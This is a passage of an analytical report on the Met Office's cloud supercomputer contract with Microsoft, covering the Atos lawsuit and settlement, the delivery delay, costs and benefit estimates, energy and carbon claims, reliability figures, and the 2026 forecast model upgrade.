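The Met Office ruled that Atos's bid did not comply with the requirements, so it never had to choose between the two bids on those marks. It announced Microsoft as the winner in February 2021, and Atos sued.

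### "Architecturally equivalent"

The case was mainly about a computer much smaller than the one that forecasts the weather. Besides the main machines, the Met Office wanted two test systems and a development system. Engineers would use the development system to start adapting code for the new supercomputer and to do work unsuitable for an operational machine. The tender documents required all three to be "architecturally equivalent" to the main supercomputer (Eyre, 2022, *Atos Services UK Limited v The Secretary of State*).

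Atos proposed two different Intel processors, Ice Lake for the development system and the newer Sapphire Rapids for the first main machine. The questions the parties drafted for expert witnesses show which differences might matter: the number of cores, the speed of each core, the type and speed of the memory, and the connections to the rest of the computer. The Met Office's assessors decided that the two systems were not equivalent and gave Atos 0 out of 5 in each of three categories, which made the whole bid non-compliant.

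A forecaster has good reason to want the systems to match, because engineers tune a weather model to its processors. If they tune it on a machine with slower memory, they can't be sure how long it will take on the main machine, and a forecast with a fixed deadline leaves little time for unexpected delays. One draft question concerned a strict version of this requirement, under which code moved to the main machine would have to use the same resources and take the same time.

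The tender documents were less clear about it. In the disputed passage, one sentence required architectural equivalence and the next two set out detailed requirements. The parties disagreed about whether those requirements defined equivalence or were additional to it. If they defined it, a development system with older chips could qualify by meeting them. Otherwise, the system also had to be equivalent in some further sense, which bidders would have had to work out for themselves. Both sides accepted that the phrase had no established technical meaning. That helps Atos a little, because a buyer that uses its own phrase has more reason to explain it.

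Atos argued that the assessors had made a manifest error. Alternatively, it said, they had applied undisclosed requirements or had read the phrase in a way that a competent bidder could not have foreseen. It also argued that excluding the bid was disproportionate when the Met Office could have asked for clarification. The government replied that the assessors had read the requirement correctly, that Atos's development system did not meet it, and that nobody had broken the procurement rules.

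Atos also claimed that Microsoft's bid was more expensive than its own and of lower quality. If that was true, Atos's exclusion almost certainly decided the contract. Quality and cost carried 90% of the marks, so Microsoft could have beaten Atos only with a big lead on legal terms. The claim is hard to check because Eyre's judgment gives neither side's price and no quality scores for Microsoft. BEIS noted in 2021 that the programme's estimated cost had risen by just over £20 million, partly because of the winner's technical solution, but it was comparing the cost with its own earlier estimate, not with Atos's bid.

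### The settlement

Eyre's judgment of January 2022 dealt only with expert evidence. Atos wanted experts to address seventeen questions, and Eyre allowed seven. These covered what the technical terms meant, how the systems worked, and how the two Intel processors differed. He refused to let experts give opinions on whether the systems were equivalent, because the court had to decide that itself by asking how a reasonably well-informed and careful bidder would have understood the phrase.

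A nine-day trial on whether the government was liable was due to begin on 9 May 2022. In such cases, an English court decides whether the buyer made a clear and important error or treated a bidder unfairly. It does not score the bids again, so even a full trial would not have established which company had offered the better supercomputer.

The parties settled in June 2022 without admitting liability, and the government paid Atos £24 million. The amount became public only in October, when BEIS published its annual report. DatacenterDynamics reported that BEIS had paid £20.7 million and the Met Office £3.3 million. The government called the settlement "in the best interest of taxpayers" and said an independent review had found that staff followed all procurement processes. Angela Rayner, then deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party, said the Conservatives were using taxpayers' money "to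 pay for their own mistakes". Atos said it was pleased to have resolved the matter.

No court decided what "architecturally equivalent" meant, whether the assessors had made an error, or whether Atos would have won the contract without it. The payment is weak evidence on any of these questions. It suggests that the government saw a real chance of losing, but £24 million is only about 2% of the value of the contract, and a defendant with a fairly strong case might pay that much to remove the risk.

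### Nearly three years late

Microsoft was due to start the service in July 2022. Forecasts moved to it in May 2025, 34 months later.

The lawsuit does not seem to have caused the late start. The Met Office signed the contract during the case, which ended a month before the planned start. BEIS had listed the lawsuit as a risk to the programme, but neither BEIS nor its successor named it as a cause of delay.

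BEIS blamed the pandemic for the delay. Its most senior official, Sarah Munby, wrote an assessment in September 2022, two months after the planned start. She said the pandemic had reduced chip manufacturing in Asia and called this "a global market failure". By then, Generation 1 was due in the financial year 2023/24. Munby noted a continuing risk to the timetable but did not think it was reason enough to stop the project.

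The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over responsibility for the Met Office in 2023, partly blamed the supplier for the delay. In its project data for March 2024, DSIT (2025) attributed "substantial supplier delays" to both "supply chain issues and supplier performance". It did not explain what the supplier had done badly, or whether Microsoft, HPE or another company was at fault. Staff expected to finish a new plan by the end of April 2024.

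Chip shortages convincingly explain a delay in 2022, but they are a weaker explanation for 2024, when most of the industry had recovered. The change in DSIT's wording is consistent with this. Still, Atos might not have been much quicker, because its first main machine was to use Sapphire Rapids processors, which Intel did not launch until January 2023, six months after the service was supposed to begin.

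The fixed-price contract protected the budget. In 2023/24 the programme expected to spend less than half of what it had planned, because the payments moved back along with the milestones. But the Met Office still lost the better forecasts and research it had expected to produce in those years, and DSIT reduced its estimate of the programme's benefits, mainly because of the delay.

### The government's ratings

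The government publishes a colour rating for each of its major projects every year. The ratings for 2021 to 2023 come from the National Audit Office's *Department for Science departmental overview 2022-23* (2023), and the 2025 rating comes from the budget memorandum that DSIT (2026) sent to Parliament.

| End of March | Rating | Where the programme stood |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Amber/green | Days away from signing the contract |
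| 2022 | Amber | A few months before the planned start |
| 2023 | Amber | Eight months after the planned start |
| 2024 | Amber | Replanning after supplier delays |
| 2025 | Amber | Two months before the switch |

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021-22* (2022) defines amber/green as meaning that successful delivery "appears probable", and amber as meaning that it "appears feasible" despite significant problems. The programme's move from amber/green to amber may not have been a decline, because the authority abolished amber/green in June 2021 and every project with that rating had to become either green or amber. The programme may have been amber all along, since in the entry that gives the 2021 rating as amber/green, officials also wrote that it "continues to report as amber" because of its tight timetable and complexity.

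The authority's reviewers examined the programme in February 2024 and rated it green. BEIS had originally planned this review for autumn 2023, to check whether the service was ready for operational use. A few weeks later, the official in charge of the programme, who was dealing with the supplier's delays, gave it an amber rating for March. The official's caution was justified, as the forecasts did not move to the cloud service for another 14 months.

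The colours were therefore a poor guide to the delay. The authority defined an amber project as one with problems that should not cause an overrun if managers deal with them promptly. This project received three of its amber ratings after it had already missed its start date. One possible reason is that its official end date, in the summer of 2032, never moved back, so the programme was on time by that measure. Amber is also so common that it conveys little. NISTA (2026), which replaced the authority, counted 109 amber projects out of 189 in March 2026.

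### Keeping the old equipment going

The Cray machines produced the forecasts for about ten years, twice the usual life of a Met Office supercomputer. In 2021 BEIS said the programme was meant to replace the old systems by their "contracted end of life". In September 2022 Munby wrote that they were reaching the end of their life, but they ran for more than two and a half years after that.

BEIS and DSIT do not describe how the Met Office kept the old Crays running during the delay. Having two operational machines must have helped, since either could cover for the other. The ageing plant in Exeter, which was one of the reasons for leaving, also had to last nearly three years longer than planned. In hindsight, the deadline behind the 14-month procurement was less strict than it had seemed, though the Met Office could not have known in 2020 that the Crays would last so long.

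Some of the old equipment remained in use after the switch. Welsch reported in May 2025 that the Met Office's past research and weather data had moved to Azure. Five months later, however, the Met Office renewed its support contract for the software that runs its tape archive. In the contract notice, the Met Office (2025) called the archive the "sole long-term archive" for its operational and research data. Perhaps Microsoft had copied much of the data but the Met Office did not yet rely on the copy.

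The renewal covered only January to June 2026, so the Met Office probably expected to stop using the tapes by about the middle of that year. The archive may therefore have been the last part of the "transformation" that the Met Office declared complete in November 2026.

### The switch in May 2025

Met Office scientists had been using the new machines since December 2024. Starting in the spring, the Met Office ran its operational forecasts on the old and new systems side by side for more than a month. Endersby told Welsch that the overlap was long because the forecasts "can never have a stop".

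The sensible way to test a new supercomputer is to compare its forecasts and the old machine's with the weather that followed, and see whether either set is worse on average. Engineers can't just check that the two machines give the same answers, because different processors and software can round numbers slightly differently. In a chaotic atmosphere, that is enough to make two forecasts disagree about next week's weather even when both machines are working correctly. At four global runs a day, a month provides about 120 pairs of forecasts to compare.

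A parallel run also tests the steps before and after the forecast. Every day, observations have to reach the new data centres on time and results have to reach customers by their deadlines. If anything fails, the old system is still producing the official forecast.

One drawback of the timing was that a month in spring is unlikely to include a severe winter storm, when a failure would matter most. Scientists can rerun old storms on a new machine, but that doesn't show how the whole service performs on a night when everybody needs it at once. The overlap may also have been shorter than the last one, since in 2015 the Met Office planned to run the old IBM and new Cray machines together for a few months.

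The switch itself changed only which set of forecasts went to customers.

### When will Generation 2 arrive?

In 2021 Lawrence gave 2027 as the date for Generation 2, and BEIS later gave the financial year 2027/28. Both dates come from a plan in which Generation 1 would start in 2022 and run for about five years.

The delay to Generation 1 has not changed the published date for Generation 2. In its annual report of July 2025, the Met Office still expected Generation 2 in 2027, which appears to be the most recent date it has given. Selwood (2025), in a presentation on the Met Office's computers, listed Generation 2 as a future system but gave no year. The programme's entry in DSIT's memorandum of May 2026 kept the end date of 11 July 2032 but gave no date for Generation 2.

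In the same memorandum, DSIT allocated less money to the supercomputer for 2026/27 than for the year before, because of "the profile of activity". Since payments follow milestones, this is slight evidence that DSIT did not expect a large delivery before April 2027, which is consistent with 2027/28. But DSIT also described the planned spending as "ahead of milestone adjustments", so the schedule may still be changing.

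If Generation 2 arrives in 2027/28, Generation 1 will have run the forecasts for two to three years instead of five. Staff who finished moving the weather model in 2025 will have to adapt their code again almost immediately, while also replacing the model with the LFRic-based one. Delaying Generation 2 would give them more time, but would leave less of the contract in which to use the new machine. If it slipped by the same 34 months as Generation 1, it would start in 2030 or early 2031, roughly two years before the contract ends in July 2032. The optional two-year extension would then be very valuable to the Met Office.

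Outsiders will find the move to Generation 2 harder to follow. In April 2026 the government cut its portfolio of major projects from 189 to about 80, removing the Met Office's programme. DSIT says the removed projects will have "lighter-touch" reporting, so Generation 2 will probably arrive without an annual public rating.

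## What does it cost in money and energy, and what should it return?

The Met Office's supercomputing programme has a budget of £1.24 billion, most of it for Microsoft. Over ten years, that is about £1.80 a year for each person in the UK. In its final appraisal, BEIS expected benefits worth about nine times the cost.

### The published sums

In February 2020 the Met Office said the government expected to invest up to £1.2 billion in total, including an expected £854 million for the main contract. The rest was for more weather instruments, work to make use of the new capacity, and the programme office.

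Fourteen months later, *Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner (SRO) for Met Office Supercomputing 2020+ Programme* (Smallwood and Munby, 2021) made Charles Ewen personally accountable for the programme and set its budget at £1.242 billion, excluding VAT. Of this, £203.6 million was for staffing and project support. The budget included £12.3 million for "optimism bias", the Treasury's term for an allowance that planners add because they tend to underestimate costs. BEIS gave a third set of figures in its 2022 assessment.

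| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contract | £854m | £1,038m (by subtraction) | £1,034m |
| Instruments, other systems and staff | Up to £346m | £191m | £192m |
| Optimism bias | Not listed | £12m | £12m |
| Total | Up to £1,200m | £1,242m | £1,238m |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 agree to within £4 million. Compared with 2020, the contract grew by £180 million, or 21%, while the money for everything else shrank by about £140 million, so the total hardly changed. BEIS attributed a rise of just over £20 million partly to Microsoft's technical solution, but that is a small part of the difference. The rest may be work that moved from the Met Office's own budget into the contract, or what Microsoft charged for the risks it agreed to take. None of the three breakdowns lists the £24 million settlement with Atos.

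### What the Met Office has paid

The Met Office's accounts for 2024/25 treat the agreement with Microsoft as a service contract and record no lease or asset. When Microsoft reaches a milestone, the Met Office pays it a lump sum and spreads the cost over the contract. It records regular service charges as costs when they arise. The Met Office owned its old Cray supercomputer, whose book value had fallen to zero by March 2025. The land and buildings that housed it were still worth £23.9 million.

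The Met Office recorded programme costs of £45.3 million in 2023/24 and £53.5 million in 2024/25. Grants from DSIT covered both amounts, so taxpayers bore the cost and it did not reduce the Met Office's profit. By 31 March 2025 the Met Office had also prepaid £57.6 million in milestones. It had committed to pay another £756 million under the contract: £123 million within a year, £452 million over the next four years and £181 million after that.

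A £95 million milestone payment slipped from 2024/25 into 2025/26, according to DSIT (2026), and may be the largest single payment so far. The forecasts moved to the new machines in May 2025, so the payment may have depended on the Met Office accepting the machines.

DSIT's capital budget for the Met Office is a less precise guide, because it covers much more than the supercomputer. It was £382 million in 2024/25 (DSIT, 2025). DSIT first set the next year's budget at £473 million, then cut it to £393 million, and it plans £345 million for 2026/27. When an MP asked why the budget had grown, the minister attributed the change to the latest plans for the supercomputer's milestones (Murray, 2025, *Met Office*). Readers who want more detail can add up the payments in the monthly files on the Met Office's *Transparency* page, which name the supplier for every payment above £25,000.

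The accounts don't fit the £1.034 billion contract very well. With £756 million still to pay in March 2025, the Met Office should already have paid or owed Microsoft £278 million. But two years of programme costs plus the prepaid milestones come to only £156 million, and some of that went to staff and other suppliers. The Met Office would have to have spent the remaining £122 million or more before April 2023, and in 2021 officials had approved only £37.1 million for the programme up to March 2022.

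VAT might explain both this gap and the rise since 2020. Removing 20% VAT from £1.034 billion leaves £862 million, which is close to the original £854 million and fits the accounts better. But Smallwood and Munby state that their total excludes VAT. Either somebody mislabelled a figure, or the £756 million leaves out part of the contract, such as payments that are not yet certain.

### Who bears the risk?

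Under the fixed price, Microsoft has accepted the risk of general economic changes. It now pays for the supercomputer's electricity, so that risk includes higher energy prices, which can add substantially to costs. Between 2021/22 and 2024/25, the Met Office's annual spending on energy rose from £8.0 million to £13.4 million, although it used 3% less electricity.

This also explains why the allowance for optimism bias is only 1%, or £12 million. That would be reckless for a ten-year computing project if the Met Office were exposed to all the costs, but £12 million is a more normal 6% of the £191 million of work outside the contract.

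The Met Office still bears the risk on that £191 million, and it loses out if better forecasts arrive late. In July 2025 it rated the supercomputer's implementation and benefits as a red risk, even after taking measures to reduce it, and mentioned future delays and rising costs. A fixed price also gives a supplier a reason to spend less on anything the contract does not specify.

Microsoft has separately promised more than £45 million of "social value" over the ten years, for skills in the UK and for reducing the country's carbon emissions. Government contracts now have to include such commitments. The sum is about 4% of the contract's value, but it is not a discount, since Microsoft advises each year where it will apply the money. The Met Office monitors the results and reports on them publicly every year.

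### The economic case

The Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to estimate the costs and benefits of each option in pounds. They then discount the amounts for later years, because people value a benefit today more than the same benefit in ten years. Dividing total benefits by total costs gives the benefit-cost ratio, and subtracting costs from benefits gives the net present social value.

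At the outline stage, BEIS estimated a ratio of benefits to costs of 3.67 to 1 for a like-for-like replacement lasting five years. It estimated 7.69 to 1 for the option it chose, which had ten years of service and two increases in capacity.

The return on the extra money looks higher than 7.69 to 1. BEIS did not publish the cost of each option, but suppose the chosen one costs three times as much as the replacement. If the replacement cost £1, it would return £3.67, while the chosen option would cost £3 and return £23.07. The extra £2 would therefore return £19.40, or £9.70 per pound. Part of that gain comes from the service lasting twice as long rather than from faster computers.

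BEIS gave no ratios for the two larger ten-year options, so a bigger machine might have had a better return. BEIS also mentioned five options but described only four.

For the final business case, BEIS estimated benefits at nine times costs, compared with doing nothing, and a net present social value of £13.74 billion "with a 25% optimism bias". These figures are hard to reconcile because together they imply costs of £1.72 billion, while the whole programme costs £1.24 billion, and less after discounting.

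One explanation is that BEIS calculated one figure before the 25% cut to benefits and the other after it. Adding the £1.24 billion cost to £13.74 billion gives benefits of £14.98 billion. Cutting those by 25% leaves £11.2 billion, which is almost exactly nine times the cost. In that case, despite BEIS's wording, £13.74 billion is the value before the cut, and the value after it is about £10 billion. Alternatively, BEIS may have included costs outside the programme's budget.

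### Where the benefits come from

The supercomputer has economic value only when its forecasts lead someone to make a better decision. BEIS expected the benefits to come from more accurate forecasts and advice for government, defence and industry. It said experts from government and industry had helped develop the economic models, but it did not publish the models with its summary.

The Met Office's estimates for its services as a whole give an idea of what such models contain. It expects to bring the UK economy £56 billion over the next decade, or £19 for every £1 of public investment. These are some of the parts:

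| Service | Value over ten years | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | £12.5bn | Safe flights, and fuel saved by using the wind |
| Climate | £12bn | Better planning by government and industry |
| Public forecasts | £11.6bn | What people say they would pay |
| Winter transport | £1.5bn | Fewer problems on the roads |
| Flood and storm warnings | £0.8bn | Damage that people avoid |

Economists estimate the value of each service differently. For floods, they can estimate the damage in a typical year and the share that warnings prevent, which the Met Office puts at up to 10%. Nobody buys the public forecast, so economists ask people what it would be worth to them, and the answer was about £23 per person per year. For fifty million people over ten years, that comes to £11.5 billion, so the estimate seems to cover roughly the adult population.

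Those methods value the whole service, but the case for a new supercomputer depends on how much it improves the service. Economists have to estimate how much more accurate forecasts become with more computing, how many people then act differently, and how much money that saves. If each of these three estimates is 30% too high or too low, and all three errors go in the same direction, the result could be anywhere from about a third to more than twice the central figure. Even a third of 9 to 1 is 3 to 1, so the investment could be worthwhile even with quite large errors.

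A more serious problem is working out how much of the improvement in forecasts is due to computing. The Met Office says its four-day forecast is now as accurate as its one-day forecast was 30 years ago. Faster computers helped, but so did satellites and better science. The Met Office spent £47 million on satellite data in 2024/25 under a separate budget. If the government uses the same improvement to justify both the satellites and the supercomputer, it is counting the benefit twice.

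### What "doing nothing" leaves out

If the Met Office had done nothing, its old machines would eventually have failed and its forecasts would have stopped, which no government would choose. A ratio of 9 to 1 measured against doing nothing therefore includes the value of having forecasts at all, which a much smaller machine could have preserved. At the outline stage, BEIS made a fairer comparison, with a like-for-like replacement.

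The UK also paid £10.1 million in 2024/25 towards ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, which runs its own global model. The Met Office could have relied on ECMWF for global forecasts and run only a detailed UK model, but the UK would then have had less control over a service that defence and aviation depend on. BEIS's summary does not include this option.

The ratio also does not show that hiring a machine was better value than owning one. All the ten-year options were defined by their capacity. Owning a machine in a rented data centre might have produced the same forecasts, and so the same benefits, at a higher or lower cost. Both final bids were for a managed service, so comparing them does not show whether owning would have been better value.

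### What the delay did to the benefits

The service was due to run for 120 months, from July 2022 to July 2032. It began 34 months late, so without an extension it will run for 86 months. If the benefits were spread evenly over the planned term and the costs stayed the same, the benefit-to-cost ratio would fall from 9 to about 6.5.

The true loss could be smaller, because the missing months all come from Generation 1. If Generation 2 arrives on time, the years with 18 times the old capacity are still to come, and those should bring the largest benefits. The Crays also kept running, so forecasts continued during the nearly three years in which the UK in effect tried the option of doing nothing.

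Moving the same weather model to a faster computer does not improve its forecasts. The Met Office says it put stability "above all else" in the first year. It had expected its first major upgrade in autumn 2025, but customers did not receive it until January 2026, three and a half years after the service was supposed to start. The plan probably always included a settling-in period, so not all of that time counts as delay.

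### Have any benefits been measured?

The £56 billion figure is a projection, so it doesn't show whether the new supercomputer has been worth its cost. The Met Office links the estimate to an evaluation from August 2024, four months before scientists began using Microsoft's machines.

The Met Office has some evidence that people act on its forecasts. In its 2024 survey, 93% of users said they did. The RAC, a motoring organisation, reported far fewer breakdowns during Storm Éowyn in January 2025, which suggests that many drivers stayed at home. But the old Crays were still producing the official forecasts then. To measure the new machine's benefit, researchers would need to show that its forecasts are better than the Crays' would have been and that people made better decisions as a result.

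BEIS made the Met Office responsible for tracking the benefits and reporting on them quarterly to the government's major projects portfolio. The programme has since left that portfolio, so the Met Office no longer has to file those reports, just as the benefits should be starting to appear. It could still publish an evaluation.

### Electricity

In 2024/25 the Met Office's sites used 56,061 megawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 6.4 megawatts. The old supercomputer in Exeter used most of this electricity, and cooling it took most of the headquarters' water.

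The Met Office's table of energy use covers Exeter and its frontline sites, but not Microsoft's data centres. Its account of the first year in the cloud gives the number of processor cores and the peak speed, but no power figure. Third-generation AMD server chips with 64 cores typically have a rated power of 225 to 280 watts, so 1.8 million cores would need roughly six to eight megawatts when busy, not counting memory, networks and cooling.

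If that is about right, the new service uses at least as much electricity as all the Met Office's sites did before. But it does up to six times as much work with it, so each forecast should need far less energy.

### What "100% renewable" means

The Met Office planned to run the new supercomputer on 100% renewable electricity. That percentage refers to the electricity Microsoft buys. The power that reaches the data centre is a mix, because wind farms, gas plants and nuclear reactors all feed the National Grid. A company can buy enough renewable electricity or certificates to match its use over a year, but forecasts have to run every night, including still winter nights when gas plants supply much of the power.

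The effect of buying renewable electricity on emissions depends on the type of purchase. A long contract that helps a developer finance a new wind farm can add clean electricity to the grid. Buying certificates from an existing wind farm may change very little, since the farm would have produced the same power anyway.

Companies calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. The market-based method uses the electricity a customer has paid for, and the location-based method uses the average for the local grid. The two methods gave very different results for the Met Office's old supercomputer. Since 2022/23 the Met Office had bought 100% nuclear electricity from EDF, which counts as zero-carbon under the market-based method. The government's reporting rules use the location-based method, under which the same electricity accounted for most of the 12,470 tonnes of greenhouse gases the Met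 Office reported from its own sites, vehicles and electricity in 2024/25.

### The promised 7,415 tonnes

The Met Office and Microsoft promised that the new supercomputer would save 7,415 tonnes of carbon dioxide in its first year. They do not seem to have said what the saving was measured against, and without that baseline the figure means little.

Under the market-based method, the old machine's electricity had almost no carbon emissions to save, because it came from nuclear power, which counted as zero-carbon. Switching to renewable power therefore makes no difference to that figure.

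Under the location-based method, 7,415 tonnes corresponds to about 36,000 megawatt-hours at the 2024 grid average, or a constant four megawatts. That is nearly two thirds of the electricity that the Met Office's sites used, so it could plausibly be the old supercomputer alone. The promise may therefore have used a different method for each machine, counting the Cray's electricity at the grid average and the new machine's renewable electricity as zero. If both were counted at the grid average, a new machine that draws six to eight megawatts would have higher emissions than the old one.

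The companies may instead have compared Microsoft's data centres with a less efficient building running the same new computers. The saving could then be real, but only relative to a hypothetical facility.

The Met Office's reported emissions should still fall sharply in 2025/26. Organisations report emissions from their own sites and electricity separately from their suppliers' emissions, and the supercomputer now counts under suppliers. The Met Office aims to cut its total emissions, including its suppliers', by 70% by 2030. It tracks progress with the market-based method, which will count Microsoft's renewable electricity as zero however much the machines use. Emissions from manufacturing the machines will still count, and Generation 2 will add more.

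## How well has it worked since 2025?

The Met Office reported high availability, the share of time in which a system is usable, for the service's first year. ITPro's *Met Office hails huge efficiency gains in first year of cloud supercomputing* gives its figures as 100% for critical workloads, 99.95% for "integrated services" and 99.77% for the supercomputer. Computer Weekly repeats two of them, and neither publication mentions an outside auditor. The Met Office chose the service and Microsoft earns its fees by keeping it available, so both have an interest in high numbers.

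### Twenty hours a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so small differences between these percentages matter.

| | Availability | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Critical workloads | 100% | None |
| Integrated services | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| "Three nines", for comparison | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Supercomputer | 99.77% | 20.1 hours |

ITPro also reports that Charles Ewen, the Met Office's chief information officer, said the 1.8 million cores run at "three-nines uptime" (99.9%). The supercomputer's 20 hours of recorded downtime were more than twice what that allows. Ewen may have been speaking loosely or describing the service as a whole. He may also have excluded planned maintenance, as many computing contracts do, but his figure would then be right only if at least 11 of the 20 hours were planned.

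The Met Office has not explained what counts as downtime. The four quadrants are separate machines that would rarely all stop together, so 99.77% is probably an average across them. One quadrant out of use for 80 hours would give the same figure as all four out of use for 20. The 100% could mean either that a machine was always ready to run the forecasts or that the results always came out on time. If the Met Office rounded it to two decimal places like the other figures, there could also have been up to 26 minutes of failure.

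The Met Office produces charts for airlines showing hazards along flight routes, using each of the day's four main model runs. Its target for 2024/25 was to issue no more than three charts a quarter later than seven hours after the run's starting time, which means 99.2% on time. The percentage of charts issued on time in the first year on Microsoft's machines would be more useful to an airline than the supercomputer's availability.

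### How critical work can reach 100%

The critical forecasts need only a small part of the system. If each quadrant has a quarter of the cores, the main global forecast uses about 12% of one quadrant. When a quadrant fails, staff can run the forecast on another and make research jobs wait. By mid-2025, staff were running more than 200,000 jobs a day on the new systems. At that rate, twenty hours of complete downtime in a year would delay about 170,000 jobs, and customers would not notice if they were all research jobs.

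A spare machine greatly reduces downtime if the two machines fail independently. Suppose each is available 99.77% of the time, and so down 0.23% of the time. Both would be down at once for 0.0023 × 0.0023 of the time, or about three minutes a year. With four machines, the total would be less than a thousandth of a second a year.

That last number is not credible, because the machines are not independent. They run much of the same software, the same staff look after them, and the two at each site may share power and cooling. If 5% of one machine's 20 hours came from a fault that also stopped the other, both would be down together for an hour a year, about twenty times as long as the calculation for independent machines gives. A second machine protects well against a broken part, but much less well against a faulty update that staff install on every machine or a failure in the wider Microsoft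 cloud.

One year without a critical failure is also a small sample. A service that fails critically at random, once a year on average, still has a 37% chance of getting through any particular year without a failure. But the first year included a winter, which the parallel run in spring 2025 could not. Storm Goretti gave the Met Office website its busiest day of the season on 8 January 2026, and the critical forecasts kept running.

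### Was the Cray less reliable?

According to the Met Office, availability and reliability in the first year "matched or even exceeded" those of earlier systems. It has not published the figures for the Crays, so outsiders cannot check this. The Crays had a spare for the operational forecasts, so their record on critical work may have been close to 100% too. If so, the new service could hardly have beaten it, and any real improvement would be in the other two figures.

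New supercomputers have early faults and old ones wear out, so a fair comparison would use the Crays' first year or their whole life, not just their final years, when they were overdue for replacement.

Erin Chapple, a Microsoft vice president, told ITPro that automated monitoring on Azure finds and fixes faults faster than was possible on the Met Office's own premises. ITPro attributes almost the same sentence to Ewen. Faster repairs are plausible because Microsoft has far more machines to learn from, but neither Chapple nor Ewen gave a repair time.

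### The first new science

The forecasts changed little for eight months while the Met Office prioritised stability. *Recent model upgrades at the UK Met Office* (Woodhams, 2026) describes the January 2026 upgrade as the first major one on the new platform. Meteorological Technology International reported the upgrade on 9 February.

Some of the improvement comes from aircraft data. Air traffic control radars use a system called Mode-S to query passing planes, which reply with details such as their speed and heading. The difference between a plane's movement through the air and its movement over the ground gives the wind, and its airspeed compared with the speed of sound gives the temperature. The upgrade added temperatures from European flights and a new set of observations from around the world. According to the Met Office's *Changes & Updates*, these additions help most in the first three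 days of a forecast, in the northern hemisphere and the tropics.

The Met Office also changed the physics of the global model. The model's 10 km boxes are too coarse to show individual thunderstorms, so it estimates their combined effect, and scientists revised that estimate. They also added a correction, nicknamed the "fountain buster", for places where winds converge on an area about the size of one box. The older method did not account exactly for what the air carried into such places. The correction may be why the Met Office now reports fewer unrealistic spikes of rain. The model also simulates the strength of tropical cyclones more realistically, which allowed the Met Office to retire a separate cyclone model it had introduced as a stopgap.

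The biggest change to the UK model is a new way of calculating how droplets and ice form, grow and fall, called CASIM. A simpler scheme records only the mass of each kind of water in a grid box and relies on assumed particle sizes, while CASIM also records the number of particles. Size matters because a gram of water in thousands of tiny drops drifts down as drizzle and may evaporate on the way, while the same gram in a few large drops soon reaches the ground.

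A second new scheme deals with partly cloudy boxes. At the top of a layer of low cloud, a single box may contain damp air from below and dry air from above. The scheme allows for both instead of spreading the moisture around one average, so the model can keep a thin sheet of cloud that it might otherwise lose.

The Met Office also changed how the UK model uses observations. It dropped an older method that heated the model's air where radar had detected rain, and improved how the model uses the radar signal itself. It also brought back visibility observations, with better quality control, according to the Met Office's *New scientific model upgrade is a major step forward*.

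The global ensemble gained three days, but the improvements had the side effect of making its members slightly more alike. When members agree too closely, forecasters become overconfident, so scientists retuned the model's random variations to restore some of the difference.

### How much better are the forecasts?

Based on its trials, the Met Office expected its scores to improve by an average of 1% for single global forecasts and 2% for the global ensemble. The ensemble score measures how far the predicted range of outcomes lies from what happened, so a forecast scores worse if it is too vague or wrong.

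Those gains are small but normal for this field. In 2024/25 the Met Office's target for the global ensemble was a 1% improvement over three years in at least eight of twelve measures. The gains are also averages. In some seasons the trial results for Europe were mixed, and forecasts of near-surface winds in the tropics got worse because the new model makes the winds too strong.

In the UK, the results depended on the type of weather.

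| | Better | Worse or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Realistic patterns; scores over an area | Slightly worse probability scores |
| Cloud | Amount of cloud and height of its base | Errors in cloud amount vary with the weather pattern |
| Fog and visibility | Main UK forecast, at all ranges | Ensemble, at longer ranges |
| Temperature | Much smaller bias in winter | Cold bias in summer slightly worse |

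Rain forecasts can improve by one measure and get worse by another because sharper forecasts are easier to get wrong. If a shower wets four squares on a map of 100, a forecast that puts it in the four squares next door has four misses and four false alarms. Square by square, that is worse than a forecast of no rain, which has only the four misses, but it is perfect over the whole map because it predicts that 4% of the area will be wet. The Met Office described the old model's rain as "blobby", and a blob that covers both places scores better square by square. The sharper rain is probably more useful to a flood forecaster watching a river catchment, but somebody deciding whether to take a coat to the shops may not notice any difference.

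Fog forecasts have improved less than the publicity suggested. In the Met Office's announcement, Lord Vallance, the science minister, named cloud and fog as the main gains. The main UK forecast improved, but the ensemble's visibility forecasts improved only at short range and got worse at longer range. The Met Office considers the ensemble's scores more trustworthy. Most of the deterioration was in forecasts of fairly good visibility, which matters less to users than thick fog.

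Meteorologists who compared the old and new forecasts by eye preferred the new ones overall, though not in every detail. They particularly liked the new forecasts of cloud base height and of light rain along weather fronts.

All these results come from tests before the switch. Since then, the Met Office has reported that in spring 2026 its wind speed forecasts were within five knots 90% of the time at one day ahead and 81% at five days. For minimum temperature, the figures were 86% and 59%. Judging whether the upgrade worked would require the same figures for earlier springs, and even then one spring may be easier to forecast than another. Will Lang, the chief meteorologist, said the Met Office had "retained" its performance, which doesn't suggest a large improvement.

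### Which changes needed the new computer?

Vallance credited the supercomputer with the better forecasts, and ITPro writes that the new model would have been impossible without the Microsoft partnership. A comparison with the old set-up gives little support for this. The comparison's 2021 column comes from Lawrence (2021), in *Met Office HPC*, and the other column comes from the Met Office's descriptions of its current models.

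| | 2021, on the Crays | 2026, on Microsoft's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Global grid | 10 km, 70 levels | The same |
| Longest global forecast | 6 days | 7 days |
| Global ensemble | 18 runs at 20 km, to 7 days | 18 runs at 20 km, to 10 days |
| UK grid | 1.5 km, 70 levels | The same |
| UK forecasts per day | 24, of which two reach 5 days | The same |
| UK ensemble | 12 runs, four times a day, to 54 hours | 3 runs every hour, to 5 days |

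The main weather models have kept their existing grids, although Penny Endersby, the chief executive, said in July 2025 that the first upgrade would bring "enhanced modelling resolution". The UK ensemble now simulates 3.3 times as many hours of weather a day as in Lawrence's list. The January 2026 changes did not include this increase, so the Met Office may have made it while the Crays were still in use.

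The clearest use of extra computing in the upgrade is the longer global ensemble, but the extra three days take less than 1% of the new system's time. Extending the 18 coarse runs takes about one and a half times as much computation as a seven-day global forecast. This happens four times a day, which adds up to about six such forecasts, each occupying 3% of the system for an hour. The Crays had a sixth of the capacity, so they could have handled the extension with less than 5% of their time, though researchers would have had to give up a little computer time.

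The new physics also needs more computing power, because a model that includes droplet counts has more numbers to update in every grid box. The Met Office has not published how much more, but the increase would have to be very large to require six times the capacity.

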